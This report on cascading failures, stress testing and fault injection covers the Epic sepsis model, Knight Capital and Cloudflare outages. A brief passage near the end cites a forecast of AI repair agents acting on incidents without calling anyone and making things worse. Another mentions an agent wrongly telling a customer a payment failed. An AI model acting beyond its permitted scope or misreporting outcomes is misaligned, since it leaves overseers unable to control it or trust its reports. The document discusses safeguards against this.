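A group of N servers, each running at a fraction u of its capacity, can survive k failures if u is no more than (N − k)/N. If ten servers are each handling 85 requests, the other nine can carry the full load when one fails. A second failure pushes the remaining eight over their limit, and the whole service stops.

The outcome depends on what an overloaded server does. If each of those eight servers had answered 100 requests a second and refused the rest, the group would still have handled 800 of 850 requests a second, or 94 percent, despite the two failures.

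In this kind of cascade, parts fail one after another, and the load on each remaining part rises just before it fails. A defect that all the servers share can look the same from outside, and at Microsoft both were present. To tell them apart, an engineer can check whether a server at normal load would also have failed.

### Networks that depend on each other

Failures can also spread without any load moving, when parts need one another to work at all. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which was published in *Nature* in 2010. Their model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station depends on one particular computer, which also depends on that station. A part also stops if it loses its connection to the largest cluster in its own network.

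Suppose some stations fail at random. Their computers stop, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those stop too, and so do their stations. Failures spread back and forth between stations and computers until no more parts fail or none are left.

For very large networks with random links, the result follows from a short equation. Let p be the share of stations that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per part, and P the share of stations still working at the end. A part has on average kP links to the working cluster, so the chance that it has none is e^(−kP). In a single network, a station works if it survived and has at least one such link. In the double network its computer needs one too, so the term appears twice:

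```
Single network:   P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))
Double network:   P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²
```

With four links per part, the solutions are:

| Stations that survive the initial damage | Still working, single network | Still working, double network |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks continuously to nothing. The double network still has more than a third of its stations when 38 percent have failed, but has none left when 39 percent have failed.

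Near the critical point, the cascade can take a very long time. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (2012) describes a long plateau before the collapse, during which the damage spreads slowly and an operator might think the worst was over. A network in which a few parts have very many links withstands random failures better than others when it stands alone, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that two such networks are more vulnerable than other pairs when they depend on each other.

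Real systems break most of the model's assumptions:

- Parts can often work for a while without their partners, on batteries or under manual control. A 2010 review with the same title as the original paper, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), explains that the decline becomes continuous again if only a small enough share of parts depend on the other network.
- A group of parts cut off from the main cluster may keep running, like a hospital with its own generator.
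- Storms and attackers don't choose parts at random, and real links tend to join places that are near each other. The form of the collapse then depends on how far the dependencies reach, according to *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023).
- Engineers repair things while the cascade is still going on.
- Most organisations' systems have dozens of parts, whereas the equations describe networks so large that chance averages out.

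An analyst therefore shouldn't use the 39 percent figure to set a limit for a real system. But the model does justify looking for pairs of systems that depend on each other, such as a network that engineers can repair only by logging in through it. Analysts can look for a failure that returns to the system where it began and disables parts that survived the first time.

### When decline stays gradual

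None of these mechanisms leads to abrupt failure in every system. Service from a queue declines gradually if the team turns away what it can't handle. At 110 percent load, the team answering the delivery robots could refuse one question in eleven immediately and still answer 91 percent of them promptly. A fixed limit does little harm at any one moment if cases reach it at different times. A loop with a factor of 0.5 doubles the effect of a lasting disturbance, which may be harmful, but the effect then stops growing.

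The mechanisms often act in sequence, so an analyst has to follow the disturbance through the whole system. In the invented bank, a fixed limit sent almost every transfer to a small team, and the resulting queue delayed the transfers. A buffer can interrupt the sequence. If the transfers had been payments due in a month, the bank could have corrected the model before any were late.

Records of small incidents help distinguish the mechanisms. Suppose the robot team has been at 110 percent load for an hour, and load then falls to 75 percent. The backlog is 240 questions, and the team can now answer 10 more a minute than arrive, so the queue should clear in 24 minutes. If there is still a queue after an hour, something is adding work, most likely retries or robots getting in one another's way. Incidents in which load stayed well below the limit are less useful, because the gradual and abrupt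 curves may both be flat in that range.

The analyst also has to decide how large a disturbance to consider. The range should include both ordinary variation and faults in the systems that supply the data, such as the duplicated columns at Cloudflare.

The inputs to these calculations are uncertain, and small errors matter a great deal near a critical point. If an answer takes 32 seconds instead of 30, the team that seemed to be at 95 percent load is at 101 percent. An analyst should repeat each calculation with the least favourable plausible values. If any of those values produces an abrupt decline, the organisation should plan for one until a test rules it out.

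## Testing the system under changed conditions

Tests can replace uncertain estimates of answer times, retry rates and scores with measurements, but the usual test of a machine-learning model can't do this. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the part they set aside. Both parts come from the same source, so the result estimates average performance as long as new cases resemble old ones. A larger test set makes that estimate more precise but doesn't add new conditions. The invented bank could have tested its model on ten more years of ordinary transfers without learning what a rush of honest savers would do.

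### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a model alerts nurses to sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It catches 80 percent of the patients who have sepsis and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who don't. Conditions can shift for this model in three ways:

- The inputs change. The hospital opens a children's ward, and the model receives pulse rates that were rare in its training data.
- The outcome rate changes. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model sends 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones. If only 20 have it, the model sends 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so the share of correct alerts drops from 47 to 14 percent although the model's error rates are the same.
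- The relation between inputs and outcome changes. A new virus causes fevers, and a fever is no longer such good evidence of bacterial infection.

Testers can often simulate the first two changes with old records, by including more children or fewer septic patients. They can't do this for a changed relation, because no old record shows what a fever will mean next year. For example, *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* warns that a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination would dangerously overestimate deaths afterwards. To test for a changed relation, testers have to invent cases or borrow them from a place where the change has already happened.

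*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists causes of dataset shift that a hospital can check for. A routine update to the records software may alter the definition of a variable. A merger may bring in rural patients. If insurers pay more for sepsis than for other diagnoses, doctors may record it more often.

Some loss of accuracy in a new setting is normal. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81 percent were less accurate on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes. Each comparison covers only one change of setting, so the results don't show whether accuracy would fall gradually or abruptly as conditions moved further from the original ones.

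### Models that tie on the usual test

Two models can do equally well on the usual test and still react differently when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that perform about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which of these models the developers get.

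One example is a forecast made early in an epidemic. Infections at first grow at a daily rate of b − 1/D, where b is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.1 both when b is 0.2 and D is 10 and when b is 0.6 and D is 2. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well, but the standard equations predict that 15 percent of the population will be ill at the peak for the first pair and 1.5 percent for the second.

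D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger model with far more training data was much more accurate on both, but its copies also varied more on the pixelated photographs than on the ordinary ones.

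Later researchers compared different models instead of copies of one. Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that image models with higher ordinary accuracy usually did better under shift too. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the 50 copies had such similar ordinary scores that those scores could predict little about how the copies would differ under shift. Teney and colleagues then found real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under shift. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a reasonable first filter for choosing between models, but it can't replace a stress test.

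A stress test result applies only to the trained copy that was tested. If a vendor retrains a model with the same data and settings, the customer still has to repeat the test. Developers can also train several copies and keep the one that does best under stress, usually with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but they then need new stress tests to evaluate the copy they chose.

### Epic's sepsis warning

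Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

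*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.63 means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scores the patient with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model sent alerts for 18 percent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, so only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

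Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors, but one of them said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of cases and would have missed more. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

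Then conditions shifted. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19:

| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
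| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after, the number of patients fell by 35 percent and the number of alerts rose by 43 percent. In the first week, the total number of alerts alone would have looked normal, because the fall in patients offset the rise in the share of patients with alerts.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute the false alerts to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues, who did not measure accuracy, are more cautious and point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients behind. The cancellations alone can't explain the increase. Even if none of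 the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to 14 percent of the remaining patients, but the actual figure was 21 percent. The other 410 alerts must have come from sicker patients, a changed relation, or both. Whatever the cause, the nurses had to deal with these extra alerts, and an accuracy test would not have predicted how many there would be.

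Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, which had gone back to using the first version's alerts. The second version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. The first version's AUC at the same sites was between 0.65 and 0.84.

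False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The measured accuracy may also be too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The study covered normal operation between 2023 and 2025, so it does not show how the new version would perform in another pandemic. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic.

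### Testing the whole system

To rehearse for the conditions of spring 2020, hospitals would have needed a test that included the nurses. The hypothetical case below shows how such a test works.

A hospital pharmacy uses a model to check 600 prescriptions an hour for dangerous doses. The model flags 5 percent of them, or 30 an hour. Six pharmacists review the flagged prescriptions, each taking six minutes per case, so together they can decide 60 an hour. The wards need each decision within half an hour.

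The testers choose which changed conditions to test from the loss scenarios in the hazard analysis (STPA). In one scenario, an epidemic raises the number of prescriptions by half. In another, an update to the records software changes how it stores patients' weights, and the model flags 8 percent of prescriptions. The epidemic alone produces 45 cases an hour and the update alone produces 48, so the pharmacists can cope with either. Together they produce 900 × 0.08 = 72 cases an hour, and the queue grows by 12 every hour. This combination is also more likely than it seems, because a hospital may rush out a software update during an epidemic to record a new disease.

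The testers now keep the number of prescriptions at 900 an hour and raise the share that the model flags until decisions come too late. The figures assume that cases arrive evenly throughout an eight-hour shift, and the last column allows for the six minutes a pharmacist spends on each case:

| Share flagged | Cases per hour | Longest wait in the shift | Decided within half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
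| 5% | 45 | None | 100% |
| 6% | 54 | None | 100% |
| 7% | 63 | 24 minutes | 100% |
| 8% | 72 | 96 minutes | 25% |
| 9% | 81 | 168 minutes | 14% |

The pharmacy's performance collapses between 7 and 8 percent, which is more useful to know than that it passed at 7. The testers should record the whole curve and add measurements where it is steepest. They also have to run the test for as long as the disturbance might last. After one hour at 8 percent, the longest wait is only 12 minutes, so the pharmacy would have passed a one-hour test.

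The table uses a figure of six minutes per case, measured on a quiet day. In a drill with real pharmacists, phones ringing and a colleague off sick, a case might take eight minutes. The team could then decide only 45 cases an hour, and the epidemic alone would use all of its capacity. Testers therefore need to put the load on the people as well as the model. They should also test the system at its current size, since the confirmation rule in Waymo's cars had worked in smaller blackouts.

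D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to test the model itself. Testers can compare results for separate groups, such as children and adults. They can change the whole test set, for example by using images from a new camera. Or they can change one detail of a single case that shouldn't affect the answer, and check whether it does. For example, a pharmacy could enter the same patient's weight in pounds and then in kilograms.

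D'Amour and colleagues also found that adding a second change to a first can lower performance further. They trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury, and all scored similarly on the ordinary test. When they moved patients' records to a different time of day, the scores fell and varied more between versions. When they also removed blood tests that doctors don't need for the diagnosis, the scores fell again. They did not test the second change alone, so its separate effect is unknown. The models had partly learned the hospital's routine, in which staff order extra tests for patients who worry them.

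Testers should not push a working pharmacy until it fails. They can instead replay altered records through a copy of the software and have staff decide the cases in a drill. Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running a model in a new setting without showing its output to clinicians. This would show how many alerts the model produces, but not how people would respond to them.

### Breaking parts on purpose

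The pharmacy's parts all work during these tests, whereas in fault injection engineers deliberately make a part fail, for instance by delaying a reply, corrupting a file or cutting a connection, and watch how the rest of the system responds. Chaos engineering does this to systems that are serving real customers. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools for causing failures on purpose. Engineers predict what customers should notice, which is usually nothing, then cause a small failure and stop the experiment if the prediction is wrong. They need this precaution because a test can cause a real failure, as a routine load test did at Twitter.

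A team that uses an AI service can inject the faults its supplier might cause. It can block or slow the connection to the model, or cut an answer off halfway. It can also replace every score with zero, as happened to some of Cloudflare's customers.

AI agents offer more places to inject faults. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults when an agent calls its model, calls a tool, or sends or receives a message. It marks each injected fault in the log, so engineers can run the same task with and without the fault and find the first step that differs.

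Rare faults matter because agents make many tool calls. If each call fails 1 percent of the time and a task needs 20 calls, about 18 percent of tasks will have at least one fault. How long a fault lasts also matters, because an agent that retries after an error will get past a brief fault but may keep retrying a permanently unavailable tool until it runs out of time or money.

Researchers published a number of such studies in 2026:

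- *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It includes permanent, brief and recurring faults, and concludes that larger models are not more fault-tolerant simply because of their size.
- *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that the way an agent receives an error changes what it does next. Testers should therefore copy the exact form of a real error message.
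- *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) concerns actions that have no further effect when an agent repeats them. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, such a design prevents a second payment. The agent may still tell the customer that the payment failed.
- *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) examines faults in messages between agents, including silent failures, in which the agents finish the task without any sign of trouble but the result is wrong.

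If engineers count only crashes and error messages in a test, they will miss silent failures, such as an agent ordering stock from last week's price list. To catch these failures, they have to check the result against a known correct answer.

This research is too new to show that fault injection reduces incidents in AI systems. The faults are artificial, and most tests use benchmark tasks. A company can still learn a good deal from its own experiments, because it only needs to know how its own system behaves.

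### What a clean result can show

Twenty conditions that can each be normal or disturbed have 190 pairs and 1,048,576 combinations. At an hour per test, the pairs would take about eight days and the combinations about 120 years. Testers can cover the pairs faster by disturbing many conditions at once, and eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of settings. But when one of those tests fails, it is hard to tell which conditions caused the failure, and one disturbance can hide the effect of another, as when a crashed tool prevents an agent from acting on bad data. It is therefore best to start with conditions that share a cause, like the epidemic and the rushed update, and test those pairs separately and at several strengths.

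The number of trials also limits what testing can show. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, as it was for the three code checkers. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be 1 percent.

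The rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions the claim is about. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 slight variations on each of ten scenarios, and the variations make no difference to the outcome. The testers then have only ten independent results, and the system could still fail in about a quarter of all scenarios. Trials also stop being valid evidence once engineers have used them to repair the system, because the repaired system will pass them whether or not it has improved elsewhere.

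Agents can behave differently each time they attempt the same task. If an agent fails a test one time in ten, a single run will probably miss the problem. Testers would have to run the test 29 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

Running more trials doesn't help if the testers share the designers' assumptions. The bank's engineers saw the share of transfers to new accounts as a clue to fraud, so they would probably have increased it only in fraudulent test cases. *SSCBench* (2026) addresses a version of this problem for agents by examining whether a fault-injection test is valid evidence for the conclusion people draw from it. For example, a simulated tool might return a clear error message when the real one would stop responding.

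Organisations can reduce this weakness by having people outside the design team choose some of the tests, and by using faults from other organisations' incident reports. They can also replay records of their own worst days, which contain combinations of events that actually occurred. Every test plan should include at least one disturbance that the designers consider impossible and explain why they think so, so that the testers can check their reasoning.

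## Loosening the couplings and limiting the damage

Once tests have shown which couplings make a system fail abruptly, its owners can, in rough order of preference, remove each dependency, add time or spare capacity, contain the failure, fall back to something simpler, or stop safely. Removal ranks first because a fallback or a stop works only if somebody or something notices the problem in time and responds correctly. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, count redundancy and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to eliminate hazards, decouple parts and reduce unnecessary complexity.

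### Removing the dependency

In the invented bank, every transfer's score depended on the share of recent transfers that went to new accounts. The engineers could let the model use that share only when it scores a transfer to a new account. A rush of savers would then no longer make another customer's rent payment look doubtful, but the bank would miss some fraud it used to catch. The change would fail if another shared input, such as the average age of the accounts receiving money, carried the same information. The engineers would therefore have to simulate the rush again.

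Air traffic control uses the same approach on a large scale. Leveson and colleagues describe how its designers divided the airspace into sectors with few, controlled handovers, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it endangered anyone. Decoupling usually reduces efficiency. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Canadian nuclear reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

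### Adding time or spare capacity

Employers could send the bank their wage files two days before payday. If the model then flagged every payment as suspicious, the engineers would have two days to find out why. This is inconvenient for employers, who will probably ask for later deadlines, and it doesn't help with payments that people make at short notice.

A second model provider is a form of spare capacity. If the first stops working, the customer's program sends its requests to the second. The customer has to tune and test its prompts for both models, and again after each update. The second provider may also be overloaded just when the customer needs it. Suppose one provider handles 60 percent of a market's requests and another handles 30 percent. If the first stops and all its customers switch to the second, the second provider's load triples. A customer should therefore reserve capacity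 in its contract with the second provider. It should also send that provider a few ordinary requests every day to check that the connection works.

### Containing the failure

Suppose an insurer's claims, chat and marketing departments share a limit of 100 open requests at its model provider. If marketing sends very long documents that take minutes each, they can soon occupy all 100 places, and claims staff get no answers. Engineers can prevent this with bulkheads, named after the walls that divide a ship into watertight compartments. If marketing has 20 places of its own, it can block only those 20, but claims can't borrow marketing's idle places on a busy day. Bulkheads fail if the departments still share something else, such as the provider's limit on words per minute for the whole account.

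A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a part that keeps failing. The insurer's program might stop calling the provider when half of its last 20 requests have failed, wait 30 seconds, and then send one test request, resuming if it succeeds. This keeps requests from piling up and gives the provider a chance to recover. The breaker also blocks some requests that would have succeeded, and if it counts only error messages, it won't react to wrong answers. If thousands of programs resume in the same second, they can overload the provider again, so engineers vary the waiting times.

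With load shedding, an overloaded service refuses some requests immediately so it can answer the others on time. Somebody has to decide which requests matter least, and departments may learn to mark everything as urgent. Programs may also resend refused requests, which brings the load back.

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to perhaps 1 percent of machines or customers, check the results, and then extend it. This delays urgent fixes, and a small first stage can miss rare faults. If the bank tries a new model on 1 percent of its transfers, which is 200 an hour, a fault that affects one transfer in 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in the first hour. A fault that appears only at peak load can go undetected through every stage, as Microsoft's did in 2026.

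### Falling back to something simpler

When new data fail a check, a program can keep using the last version that worked, which engineers call last-known-good data. This takes little effort, but the data go out of date and may no longer fit the rest of the system.

If the model is unavailable, the bank could clear every transfer to someone the customer has paid before and hold the others. Some fraud would get through, and a thief who knew the rule might try to trigger this fallback. Staff should practise with it regularly, because a fallback that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing. The fallback's output also needs a clear label, so that other programs don't mistake a missing score for a bad one.

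### Stopping safely

A kill switch lets a person or program stop an operation with one action. Stopping costs money and annoys customers, so people may hesitate to use it. The switch needs its own connection, because a command sent over a failing network may not arrive. It also has to leave the work in a known state. If the bank stops halfway through a batch of wages, somebody must be able to tell which employees already have their money. A short pause is sometimes enough. In the flash crash of 2010, the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

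### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC's press release (2013), and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

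The software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

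In July 2012 Knight added code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked, so the flag still switched on Power Peg on that server.

When the market opened, that server sent new orders endlessly for each flagged order it received. In all, the old code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy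 servers, and Power Peg started running on those too. Reverting to the previous version is often safe, but here the flag's meaning had changed between versions.

| Time | What happened | What could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight retires Power Peg | Deleting the code |
| 2005 | Knight moves the share counter | Retesting Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician misses one server | A second person's check, or a new flag |
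| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | The first of 97 automatic e-mails reports "Power Peg disabled" | An alarm, 89 minutes before the market opened |
| 9:30 a.m., almost immediately | The server keeps trading after completing an order | A program that compares outgoing orders with incoming ones |
| 9:30 a.m., probably within seconds | The account passes $2 million | A limit that blocks further orders |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 a.m. | Staff look for the cause while trading continues | A kill switch, and a rule for using it |

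The SEC names most of these measures, but deleting the code and choosing a new flag are inferences from its account. The timing of the limit is an estimate. Knight ended up with net positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it owed. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have taken effect within a second. Even if trading had started at a hundredth of that speed, the limit would have taken effect in under a minute and a half.

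Knight had copied the new code to its servers in stages, over several days. The staged copying presumably didn't reveal the mistake because orders for the new programme began only on 1 August. The firm knew how to build automatic limits, since one of its trading groups had them for certain strategies.

### Cloudflare's second outage

Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 began with a change to database permissions. The company had another outage on 5 December, which began with an attempt to protect its customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). To catch attacks, its engineers increased the amount of each incoming request that their software could inspect, and introduced this change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off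 with a kill switch.

The kill switch sent its command through a different system, which reached the whole network within seconds. Engineers had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none and failed. The command went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached every server by 08:48. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change by 09:12. The failure affected customers accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic, all of them on an older version of the software. The error did not occur in the newer version.

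The engineers had followed their written procedure. After the November outage, Cloudflare was already planning to add stages and health checks to the faster system, but hadn't finished. Those checks will make a kill switch slower, which could matter during an attack, so testing the switch on every type of rule beforehand is also worthwhile. Cloudflare (2025) named its wider repair plan "Code Orange: Fail Small". By its own assessment, the company has since completed the work that would have avoided both outages.

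### Couplings that safeguards create

A cautious default can overload the people it relies on. If the bank's fallback rule cleared 95 percent of transfers, it would still send 1,000 an hour to a team that can decide 240. The rule would have to clear at least 98.8 percent for the team to keep up.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen to loosen the coupling between a language model and a car's controls. The screen lets a person stop a mistake, but the car then depends on someone answering. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stood waiting for confirmations. Designers therefore have to specify what the car does if no one answers.

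AI agents that repair failed services can create a similar dependence. Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea, proposes that agents should respond to incidents first and call a person only for problems they can't solve. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about the one in which they attempt a repair without calling anyone and make the problem worse. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, possibly while the agents were still making more. This is a forecast, though Knight's staff made the same kind of mistake without agents. Organisations can reduce the danger by limiting agents to reversible actions, setting a maximum number of attempts, and giving staff a way to lock the agents out. The agents also shouldn't run on the service they are supposed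 to repair.

Extra backups can also increase risk. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that adding guards to nuclear facilities could make them less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains Sagan's three reasons:

- Backups may share a cause of failure. A DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic lines, but one accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all of them.
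- People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down.
- People who feel protected take more risks. Leveson and colleagues report that confidence in a second rubber seal contributed to the decision to launch Challenger.

Norman adds that dedicated workers will get round a safeguard if it stops them from doing their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door.

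These examples show that redundancy can fail, but not how often it does more harm than good. The Genesis case, for example, doesn't show that ten reviewers would have found the switches. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, demonstrates how much Sagan's result depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's calculation, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. If e is the effectiveness of each of n guards, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

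| Guards | Subtracting 15 points | Multiplying by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard already leaves the facility worse off, while under Bunn's it gains from up to five guards and loses very little from a sixth. Bunn knew of no public data on how strong these effects really are, and recommended measuring them in mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, found support for two of Sagan's three reasons in a simulation, but this doesn't establish how large the effects are in a real organisation. A software company could measure them by planting faults and comparing how many are found with one, two and three reviewers.

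### Whether better design or organisation can prevent accidents

Perrow held that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, but in *Accidents, Normal* he recommends redesigning such systems, scaling them back or abandoning them if they could cause a catastrophe. He says that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear or more loosely coupled. His best evidence is Three Mile Island and cases in which safety devices caused accidents. He also cites Sagan's study of near misses with American nuclear weapons, which favoured his theory over the idea that organisations can prevent such accidents.

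Perrow's classification is less convincing. Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and that airliners rarely crash, although he placed both among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Mining is lower on his chart and has always been dangerous. Perrow could reply that a normal accident may be very rare and that mining accidents mostly have simple causes. But he admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's coupling from how often it had accidents. If so, the chart can't be used to predict accidents.

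Bianchi and colleagues apply Perrow's theory to AI and think a normal accident is only a matter of time. They say abandoning AI is not an option, which leaves redesigning it. They make a good case that AI models are complex. Their examples of harm are weaker evidence for the theory, because most don't involve several failures interacting unexpectedly. In one, software translated "good morning" as "attack them", which got an innocent man into trouble.

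Other researchers studied high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids. A retrospective account quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* calls the best of them "nearly error free". Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists their shared habits. They look for new ways they could fail, seek several interpretations of an event, keep a few people fully aware of current operations, practise improvising, and let anyone halt the work. He argues that people and AI must work together in this way in high-risk uses, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't work like this.

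Dietterich's example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. He thinks a police force could manage this by having people check each alarm. An officer with face recognition in a body camera couldn't do that while confronting someone believed to be armed. Dietterich therefore agrees with Perrow that some systems shouldn't be used, though for a different reason.

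The researchers chose these organisations for their impressive safety records. Without comparing them with organisations that used the same practices and still had accidents, nobody can tell whether the practices made the difference. Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations had stable technology and nearly complete technical knowledge. Aircraft carriers in peacetime could also postpone flights in bad weather. A company that changes its AI model every few months has much less chance to learn from experience.

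Leveson and colleagues reject the premise, shared by Perrow and the high-reliability researchers, that accidents come from failing components. Their best counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its parts all worked as specified. They also deny that most of the systems in the high-reliability studies were tightly coupled, and argue that risk depends on a system's particular design, not on its industry. That focus on design is more useful to an engineer than Perrow's chart. But they too classify air traffic control as loosely coupled when its good record is already known. To avoid Perrow's circularity, someone would have to measure the coupling before looking at the accidents. Designers also need to know about a coupling before they can remove it.

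Knight could have prevented its loss through better design, by deleting the old code, or through better organisation, by having a second person check the servers. Perrow's argument matters most where a single accident would be intolerable, because even a very low accident rate may be too high.

### When stopping is dangerous

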